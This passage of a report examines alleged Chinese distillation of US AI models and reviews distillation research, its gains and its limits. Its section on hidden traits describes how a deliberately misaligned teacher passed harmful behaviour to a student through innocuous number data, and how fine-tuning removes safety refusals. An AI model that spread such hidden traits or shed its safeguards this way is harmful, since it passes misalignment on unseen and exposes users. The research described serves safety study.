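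Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period from people who thought they were using Kimi. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* treats all 23 million of Moonshot's exchanges as relayed requests, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of them were relayed. A developer could do this to give customers better answers, to collect training data, or both. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training. If so, Moonshot also got a supply of realistic tasks that it would otherwise have had to write or buy.

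Other US developers have made similar but less detailed complaints. According to Lawfare, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said in February that Chinese firms were harvesting their intellectual property. Google also published a threat tracker on adversarial distillation early in 2026. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to a brief report by Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Two competitors have now complained separately about Moonshot, so a faulty detection system at one company is less likely to explain all the allegations.

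### What a provider can and cannot see

A provider such as Anthropic records which account sent each request, the IP address it came from, when it was sent and what the model replied. The provider can count the requests, sort them by subject and look for links between accounts. It can't see what the customer does with a reply after receiving it. The customer might train a model on it, use it as a grade, compare it with their own model's answer, run it as code or delete it.

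Exchanges are also a poor unit for measuring training data. When an agent writes software, it typically sends a new request after every step, so one task can take dozens of exchanges. If the average were 50, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 tasks, and if MiniMax discarded half of those as wrong or repetitive, 130,000 would remain. The average and the discard rate here are invented, because Anthropic has not published the information needed to convert exchanges into training examples without such assumptions.

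Resellers make attribution harder too. Anthropic found that Alibaba used two main pools of accounts, and that some accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing every request from those accounts to Alibaba would overstate its total. Anthropic may well have separated the traffic by its content, but it has not explained how. It describes the people involved as operators affiliated with Alibaba, which does not establish whether the company's management ordered the campaign.

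Anthropic claims to know more about Alibaba than access logs would normally show. It says that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data and used it to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it doesn't say how it knows. Anthropic may have seen parts of the training system in the requests themselves, since it also says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its infrastructure for developing models. If Alibaba's engineers pasted the relevant code into Claude, that code would be much better evidence than a count of requests, and Anthropic could easily publish it in redacted form.

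Even proof that Alibaba trained on the data would not show how much the data helped. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the data, which only Alibaba could do. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes a benefit to Qwen plausible but does not show how large it would be.

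### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy US models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory whose title also calls the campaigns industrial-scale. WaterISAC, an information service for water utilities, lists the advisory's official number as AA26-251A.

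The agencies say that six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through millions of requests, starting by late 2024. The table combines the accounts in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, to make training data for R1 and apparently V3 |
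| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges since mid-2025 with 18 US models, to train Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning traces and reinforcement learning data, and attempts to manipulate Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and programming skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
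| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

Anthropic's report lists all of these six except StepFun, plus Xiaomi and SenseTime. A reader can't tell how much of the advisory is independent evidence. Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, so the agencies may have used some of the same logs. They may also have their own intelligence, which they would have good reason not to describe.

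Some details are also hard to reconcile. CyberScoop lists Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but xAI released Grok 4 about six months after R1, so its outputs can only have gone into later versions. The agencies say Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced generally available model at the time. Two days later, Anthropic described only one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and Infobae links an attempt on Fable to Zhipu, which gave up because Fable's defenses were harder to get past. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic was presenting selected cases.

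The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies infer this from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns, according to a sentence quoted by KEYT, a Californian television station. But scale is poor evidence, because a developer might make a hundred million requests either because the answers are essential or because they are cheap and slightly useful. The claim also depends on what "core" means. Distillation does not replace pretraining, which made up most of DeepSeek's reported cost for R1. The claim is more believable if the agencies mean that the companies rely on US models for the latest programming and reasoning skills, but they would need evidence from inside the companies to prove it.

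The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million for V3, saying it leaves out the cost of data acquired through malicious distillation. The figure excludes all data costs, so this omission is not evidence of distillation.

They are more careful about the Chinese state, saying that the companies "likely" acted with the government's awareness, wording that Defense One (2026) also reports. CyberScoop describes Beijing as tacitly encouraging the practice without directing it.

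### What Chinese researchers and officials wrote

In November 2026 Reuters reported on its review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The Straits Times carried the report as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In some of these documents, the people who trained the models describe what they trained them on, which access logs can't establish.

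In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had the smaller GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Qwen2.5-72B further. Within about two months of o1's preview, a university group had used a closed US model's answers to train an openly released Chinese model. The group also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

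The other example is an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the responses, and trained smaller Qwen models on the result. Alibaba staff thus acknowledged training Qwen models on a US competitor's outputs, a year before the traffic that Anthropic complained about. But the paper doesn't confirm Anthropic's account of a covert campaign behind the main Qwen releases, because the work involved small models, used OpenAI's outputs rather than Claude's, and was published openly. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions.

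Reuters concludes that distillation has moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. A former Alibaba engineer told its reporters that distillation is attractive because a team can pay once for an expensive answer from an American model and reuse it in training as often as it likes. That matters most to developers short of chips. The review doesn't show how common the practice is, because Reuters looked for documents about distillation and has no count of projects that didn't use it.

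The government documents are weaker evidence than the papers. In January 2026 eight Chinese agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial uses. Reuters found no instruction in it to distill American models. Distillation also includes compressing a large Qwen model into one small enough to run on a factory's own machines. Officials probably had something closer to this in mind, since the package aims to spread cheaper AI through industry.

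Chinese developers seem unsure where the limits are. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that developers had in recent months asked the industry regulator to clarify the line between normal use of a foreign model and collecting its outputs for training.

### The accusers' interests and the replies

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter chip controls. In February it argued that Chinese developers' rapid progress should not count as evidence against those controls, because that progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Fudan University, in Shanghai, points out that the announcement also made a case for chip controls. Anthropic's interests don't make its request counts wrong, but its claim about Chinese progress deserves more suspicion. Anthropic can count requests on its own servers, but it has no comparable view of how DeepSeek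 or MiniMax improved their models.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it accused Alibaba, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well a developer can defend its lead if rivals can copy its models. A company about to sell shares has a commercial interest in government protection, but also in not publicizing how much rivals have already taken. Fortune (2026) points to another embarrassment for Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. Like the similar complaint about OpenAI, the settlement has no bearing on whether the accusation against Alibaba is true.

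The accused companies have said very little. None of the six named in the advisory answered The Next Web's questions, and Alibaba, whose own paper Reuters described, did not respond to Reuters. Their silence is weak evidence, because a company facing possible sanctions has good reason to keep quiet whether or not the accusation is true.

The Chinese government has answered on their behalf. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and in September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", in the translation EconoTimes gives. In the Chinese wording in Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), the ministry more clearly denies both that the accusation has any basis in fact and that it has any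 basis in law.

In private, Chinese officials have relied more on the legal argument. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments. The legal argument has some merit, since distillation itself is not illegal. Caixin Global (2026) notes that it can be a legitimate research technique and that US complaints center on the volume and targeting of the Chinese campaigns. But a general defense of distillation does not cover the use of false identities or the stolen payment cards that Anthropic alleges were used.

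### Distillation and the narrowing gap

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and none offered a measurement of distillation's effect.

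The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, looked at the same question in October 2026. Its companion page, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), puts the total at at least 44.8 million exchanges from about 49,000 accounts. This total combines Anthropic's February and June figures but omits the much larger ones from September. SCSP describes the figures as a provider's allegations that nobody has independently verified, and adds that a developer's use of a reseller does not prove distillation.

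SCSP also reproduces Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Using approximate values from the chart, SCSP puts the gap between the best US and Chinese models at 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese developers with real engineering gains.

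The timing casts some doubt on the official's claim. The gap shrank most before January 2025, and by then the campaigns in the advisory had been running for only a few months, if the agencies have the start date right. The gap then grew during 2025, while the agencies say more companies were joining in. But US developers released much better models that year, and Chinese models might have fallen further behind without distillation. The narrowing in 2026, from 9 points to 5, fits the claim better because it coincides with the heaviest traffic Anthropic has reported. Even so, the index cannot show how much of Moonshot's progress came from Claude and how much from its own engineers.

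## Experiments in training one model on another's outputs

Controlled experiments can show how much a teacher's outputs improve a student, which access logs can't. A researcher can test the same student before and after training, or train several copies on different data and compare them. Most such experiments use fairly small students and teachers whose weights are public, so they only approximate what a large developer could gain from Claude. They do show what distillation can transfer, what it doesn't, and how much access to the teacher each method requires.

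### Forms of distillation and the access they need

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a a raw score z_a, then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z_a / τ) / Σ_b exp(z_b / τ).

The number τ, called the temperature, controls how evenly the probability is spread. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher's scores for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne are 4, 2 and 0. At τ = 1 the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and at τ = 2 they are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At each position the student minimizes

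−τ² Σ_a p_T(a) log p_S(a),

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. This is the version that Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, used, and they got the best students at τ = 1. The student learns from one example that Canberra is right and that Sydney is a more tempting mistake than Melbourne.

Someone who sees only the teacher's text gets the word "Canberra" but not the teacher's probabilities. They can still use the word as the target y in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the formula given earlier. Each answer is a single draw from those probabilities, so drawing several answers to the same question recovers some of the missing information.

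The teacher can also grade. A developer shows it two answers to a prompt x and asks which is better, then trains a separate reward model r to agree by minimizing

−log σ(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model then scores the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek built R1's helpfulness grader along these lines, with its own V3 as the judge. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs on which the scores clearly differed.

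In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and the teacher scores every token of it. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) uses the advantage

A_t = log P_T(y_t | x, y_<t) − log P_S(y_t | x, y_<t).

If the student gave a token a 20% chance and the teacher would have given it 60%, the advantage is about +1.1 and training makes that token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 5%, the advantage is about −1.4 and training makes it less likely. This minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, averaged over the student's own attempts. The method is a kind of reinforcement learning that scores every token, whereas R1-Zero's training gave one score to the whole attempt.

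| Form | What the teacher has to supply | Possible with text-only access? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | No |
| Fine-tuning on answers | Text, ideally with the reasoning | Yes |
| Grading | Short judgments of other answers | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | Its probability for each token the student wrote | No |

A developer with the teacher's weights, whether stolen or openly released, can use all four.

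### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known early experiment suggested that distillation was a poor shortcut. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three base models on ChatGPT's answers. The models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (another name for weights), and versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. The researchers collected the answers from about 50,000 conversations that users had posted online, 27,000 responses in a public research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord, without querying ChatGPT themselves.

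About 70 crowd workers then compared the students with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated around 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the students scored no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Training them on more of ChatGPT's answers did not raise their scores. The students had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style, which hid their mistakes from workers who did not know the subject.

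Gudibande and colleagues found that moving to a larger base model helped far more than collecting more of ChatGPT's answers. They concluded that developers should work on better base models, because matching ChatGPT broadly by imitation would take a dataset closer in size to those used for pretraining.

However, the paper found that imitation worked on a narrow task that the data covered well. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. When they trained the student model on these, its score on that test rose quickly toward ChatGPT's.

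### What R1's reasoning traces could teach

DeepSeek published much stronger results in January 2025. It fine-tuned open-weight Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. It did not use reinforcement learning on these models. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for over 10,000 steps.

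| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1,189 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1,205 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1,481 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1,691 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1,633 |
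| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 | not given |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2,029 |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME, the high-school mathematics competition, though R1 is roughly 20 times as large. It beat the model trained by reinforcement learning by 25.6 points, but that comparison involves a single reinforcement learning run, and a better method might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also leaves out the cost of making R1, which an outsider with access to R1's answers doesn't have to pay. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

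Later in January, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) got much of the same effect from 1,000 examples. They sent 59,029 questions to one of Google's Gemini reasoning models and saved its reasoning traces and answers. They discarded badly formatted questions and those that Qwen models could solve, then picked 1,000 from the rest that covered 50 fields and tended to have long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours.

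The model's score on AIME, which has only 30 problems, rose from 26.7% (8 correct) to 50.0% (15 correct). It reached 56.7% (17 correct) when the researchers also made the model think for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its teacher, Gemini, scored 60.0% (18 correct), so the apparent near-tie is a difference of one problem. On GPQA, which has 198 science questions, the model improved from 49.0% to 59.6%.

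The choice of examples mattered a great deal. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples picked at random, or on the 1,000 with the longest traces, the AIME score was on average about 30 points lower than with their selected 1,000. Training on all 59,000 gave no substantial improvement over the selected set. But selecting it required traces for all 59,000, so a provider watching its traffic would have seen tens of thousands of requests. More data can also help if it is good. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 800 times as many examples, scored 72.6% on AIME.

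Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on ways of making distillation data. In most, they fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples and changed one step in how they made the data. Drawing 16 answers per question from the teacher was an effective way to enlarge the dataset. Using questions from one or two very good sources worked better than mixing many. Their final model, trained on 1.2 million examples, scored 69.0% on AIME 2024, up from 15.0% before fine-tuning. It also beat DeepSeek's own distilled 7-billion-parameter model by an average of 12.4 points over 12 tests.

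### Why imitation worked better in 2025

Student models trained in 2025 had more to imitate than those trained in 2023. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 mostly gave conclusions, and a student can copy the form of a conclusion without learning how to reach it. R1, Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ showed users long reasoning traces in which the model tries an approach, checks it and starts again. These methods are useful on problems the student has never seen.

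The base models had also improved. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already solved 84% of a standard set of competition mathematics problems before Muennighoff and colleagues trained it. A thousand examples can't teach a model that much mathematics, so they most likely taught it to reason longer and check its work more, using what it already knew. This agrees with Gudibande and colleagues' view that the base model matters most. Good base models have since become freely available, so an excluded developer can now download one.

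The studies also differed in how closely their tests matched their training data. Gudibande and colleagues trained on general conversation and tested on facts and programming, whereas the 2025 studies trained largely on mathematics, science and code and tested on the same subjects. The earlier success with Natural Questions fits the later pattern.

Mathematics and code have the further advantage that a program can check the answers, but this seems to help the student less than one might expect. Only 53.6% of the answers in the s1 dataset were correct, according to the researchers' automatic grader. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, and none improved the student much. Checking matters more when the teacher is being trained by reinforcement learning, because it then learns only from the score.

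By the standard of s1, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek were plenty, provided they contained full reasoning.

### New abilities, or better use of old ones

A student model that scores higher may have learned to solve new problems, or may have become more reliable at ones it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes these cases using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@k is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, and when k is large it shows the share of problems the model can solve at all.

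With one attempt per problem (k = 1), models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models, but with more attempts the base models overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Reinforcement learning had made correct answers more frequent while slightly reducing the range of problems the model could solve. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. The paper concludes that distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns from its teacher.

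If that is right, distillation gives an excluded developer something that its own reinforcement learning may not. But the result comes from a single distilled model, and *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) explains it differently. DeepSeek trained that model on hundreds of thousands of R1's answers, which probably contained facts and methods that the base model lacked. The paper tested this by distilling another model using only questions that the base model could already answer correctly on some attempts. It concluded that new knowledge in the teacher's answers widened the range of problems the model could solve, while the reasoning style improved only accuracy.

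The claim about reinforcement learning is also in dispute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites later studies in which longer, more carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve. Distillation is therefore the easier way to extend that range for a small base model, but perhaps not the only one.

### Agents and long tasks

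Much of the traffic in Anthropic's reports concerned agents, which work through a task over many steps. The most thorough public experiment on distilling agents is in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 records of GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from Z.ai, working in a command-line environment.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
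|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 29.1 | 54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | 7.5 | 26.2 |
| Aider Polyglot, programming | 28.9 | 32.4 |
| MedAgentBench, medical records | 6.8 | 47.8 |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal, financial analysis | 9.3 | 44.0 |
| Average of all seven tests | 22.8 | 44.8 |

Raoof and colleagues did not use the last three tests in the table while developing the dataset, so the improvement extends beyond the tasks they tuned the dataset for. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to operate the tools at all, which would explain why the medical records score rose so much more than the programming score. The student still failed about three quarters of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

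The hard part was finding enough different tasks. Having the teacher repeat the same tasks to grow the dataset from 31,600 records to 100,000 made no clear difference, but rewriting one of the smaller sets of tasks into many variants did. If Moonshot relayed its customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, the variety of those requests would have made them valuable training material.

Distillation also made later reinforcement learning more effective. When Raoof and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the smaller Qwen3-8B, its average score on three tests rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%, presumably because the model almost never succeeded. After fine-tuning on a teacher's records, the same model scored 15.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 21.7%. A developer can thus train a student on a teacher's outputs first, then improve it with reinforcement learning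 on the developer's own chips.

Learning from finished examples has a weakness on long tasks. The student trains on the teacher's steps, but when it works alone it has to continue from its own, which may already contain a mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this exposure bias and notes that it compounds. If a student had a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step, it would make at least one in 50 steps about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that successful demonstrations may never include the decisions needed to recover from a mistake.

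On-policy distillation trains the student model on its own attempts, which a teacher model scores. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes an agent trained this way with four expert models as teachers, covering areas such as long programming tasks and web search. For each task, the training software selected the expert for that area and used the log-ratio of the expert's and student's token probabilities as the advantage. It limited this value to between −c and c so that one extreme token could not dominate. The student needs to be reasonably competent already, or its attempts will not be worth scoring.

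On-policy distillation still has problems on long tasks. One explanation is that the student reaches situations where the teacher's scores are unreliable. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested this by letting the teacher take over late in an attempt, at points where it disagreed most with the student. In every environment, the teacher did better from there than the student had, so it could still do the task even though its token-by-token scores were a poor guide for the student. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) lets the teacher take over for a short stretch, then checks whether the student continues better afterwards. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, this beat plain on-policy distillation by an average of 16.6 points across three simulated environments.

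These methods rely on the teacher's probabilities, so a customer of a closed model cannot use them without changing them. But having the teacher take over from the student requires only text. An outsider could send a closed model the student's half-finished work, ask it to continue, and fine-tune the student on the continuation. This would provide a cruder version of the same correction.

### Where distillation falls short

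The best available model is often not the best teacher. Raoof and colleagues had five teacher models produce 10,000 records each, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter student on each set. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five on the tests but produced the worst student, which scored 3.8% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 8.6% for the student trained on GLM-4.7's records. Guha and colleagues also got better students from QwQ-32B than from R1, although R1 itself scores higher.

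There are several possible reasons, and Raoof and colleagues' comparison doesn't distinguish between them. A strong model's traces may be too long or complicated for a small student to absorb, which is why *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends choosing the teacher to suit the student. QwQ's style may also have been easier for Guha and colleagues' student to learn because both models came from the Qwen family, though that can't explain GLM's success with a Qwen student. With Codex, OpenAI may have withheld the model's full reasoning, as it did with o1, which would have left the student less to imitate.

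Busbridge and colleagues, at Apple, measured a similar effect under tighter control. They trained students by matching probabilities during pretraining, with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Their measure was the loss, the average surprise at each next token, where lower is better. In outline, the student's loss L_S follows

L_S = L_T + g · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ,

where L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's size, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. The second term is the part of the teacher's behavior that the student fails to reproduce. It shrinks with a larger student or more data, but the factor g grows as the teacher gets better relative to what the student could learn by itself. Improving the teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second, and past some point the student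 gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

The same experiments found that distillation is never better than ordinary pretraining if the developer also has to train the teacher and wants only one student. If the teacher already exists, as it does for an excluded developer with someone else's weights, distillation works better up to a certain amount of data or compute, beyond which ordinary pretraining catches up. That amount rises with the student's size. But the experiments only went up to 12.6 billion parameters, and they trained students to match the teacher's probabilities, so they are weak evidence about fine-tuning on Claude's answers.

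A teacher's answers can still improve a model after fine-tuning on them stops helping. The Allen Institute for AI found that further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3-32B made its Olmo 3 reasoning model worse. The model improved when the team instead trained it to prefer those answers over answers from a tiny Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. This method needs only text, so it would also work with a closed teacher.

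Broad knowledge transfers worst. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion model beat GPT-4o on AIME, 28.9% to 9.3%, but scored only 33.8% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9% and guessing would give 25%. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many specialist subjects, Guha and colleagues' student scored 10.2%, slightly below its 12.7% before training. Longer reasoning does not make up for missing facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that giving reasoning models more time on 1,000 factual questions did not consistently improve their accuracy and sometimes led them to invent more facts.

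Skills outside the training data improve unevenly. Raoof and colleagues tried 95 sources of tasks, and the one that worked best for fixing bugs raised the student to 32.3% on SWE-Bench but only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench. Questions from a computer-help forum raised it to 13.3% on SWE-Bench and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench. A developer who wants to match a teacher on every skill has to know which skills the student lacks and collect examples of each.

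### Hidden traits and lost safeguards

A student model can acquire traits that nobody can see in its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a small OpenAI model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned an unmodified copy of the same model on them. Asked for its favorite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. When they repeated the experiment with a teacher deliberately trained to behave badly, its student gave harmful answers to some ordinary questions, though it too was fine-tuned only on numbers.

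The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The paper explains this mathematically. If two models start from the same weights and one changes slightly, a small step in training the other to imitate its outputs, on any subject, also moves the other's weights toward that change. This does not hold for models with different starting weights.

A Qwen model trained on Claude's answers is therefore unlikely to pick up Claude's hidden traits this way, though it will pick up whatever traits the answers show openly. The danger is greater when several excluded developers build on the same open release and train on each other's outputs, because a flaw in one model could spread to the rest through data that looks harmless.

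Safeguards transfer less reliably than skills, and some of them are not in the model at all. DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 questions about dangerous or offensive subjects, with GPT-4o judging the answers. R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time on its own and 8.5% of the time with the filter that DeepSeek runs around its own service. A student model trained on R1's outputs doesn't get that filter, and neither does anyone who downloads R1's weights.

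A student model can also learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training data includes refusals. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models produced less toxic text than the LLaMA models they were built on. But a dataset of mathematics or programming contains few refusals, and training on it can make the student less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a dataset of harmless instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from under 1% to about 16%. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model distilled from R1 was also less safe than the Llama model it was built on.

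A developer can repair this with its own safety training, but that takes separate work. To train R1's safety grader, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe, and a developer who trains a model only on R1's answers to math problems gets none of the benefit of that work.

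## Estimates of the compute and time that distillation saves

Experiments such as DeepSeek's measure the benefit of distillation in test scores. Someone designing a consolidation regime would find it more useful to know how much compute another model's outputs can replace, and how much sooner they let a developer reach a given capability. No developer has published a comparison of the same large model trained with and without a rival's outputs, so estimates rely on test scores, company filings and past trends. Epoch AI's estimate from April 2026 has the most detailed explanation.

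### A tenfold gap in compute

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI asks whether developers with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. A method that halves the cost of training for everyone, for example, leaves the gap unchanged.

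Epoch AI doubts that developers with less compute will invent better methods faster. A shortage of chips pushes developers to use compute efficiently, and those with small training runs lose less when a risky idea fails. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some methods save more compute on larger runs. The leading companies also pay early-career researchers more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Reasoning models and most other major advances came from companies with plenty of compute, though Epoch AI concedes that these companies may not have needed all of it.

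Epoch AI also gives reasoning models as its best example of one developer copying another's methods. It estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, which would mean DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics with a tenth of the compute. The figure for o1 is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards. If DeepSeek did train on o1's outputs, some of the saving also came from distillation. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can close a tenfold compute gap in general, partly because the leaders can copy methods too, most easily from developers who publish their models.

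### The evidence for a several-fold saving

Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising of the three. Its first piece of evidence is DeepSeek's experiment distilling R1 into Qwen2.5 models. The distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach their scores on GPQA's science questions, and at least a hundred times less to reach their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems.

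The student models and their training are the same for both tests, so the estimated saving depends heavily on the test. MATH mostly requires step-by-step working, while GPQA also requires facts, which distillation transfers less well. Epoch AI therefore looked for models that keep about 95% of their teacher's performance across many subjects, but found less evidence.

Epoch AI first considered Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, and therefore with a sixth of the pretraining compute. But the Allen Institute for AI also improved other parts of the training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation.

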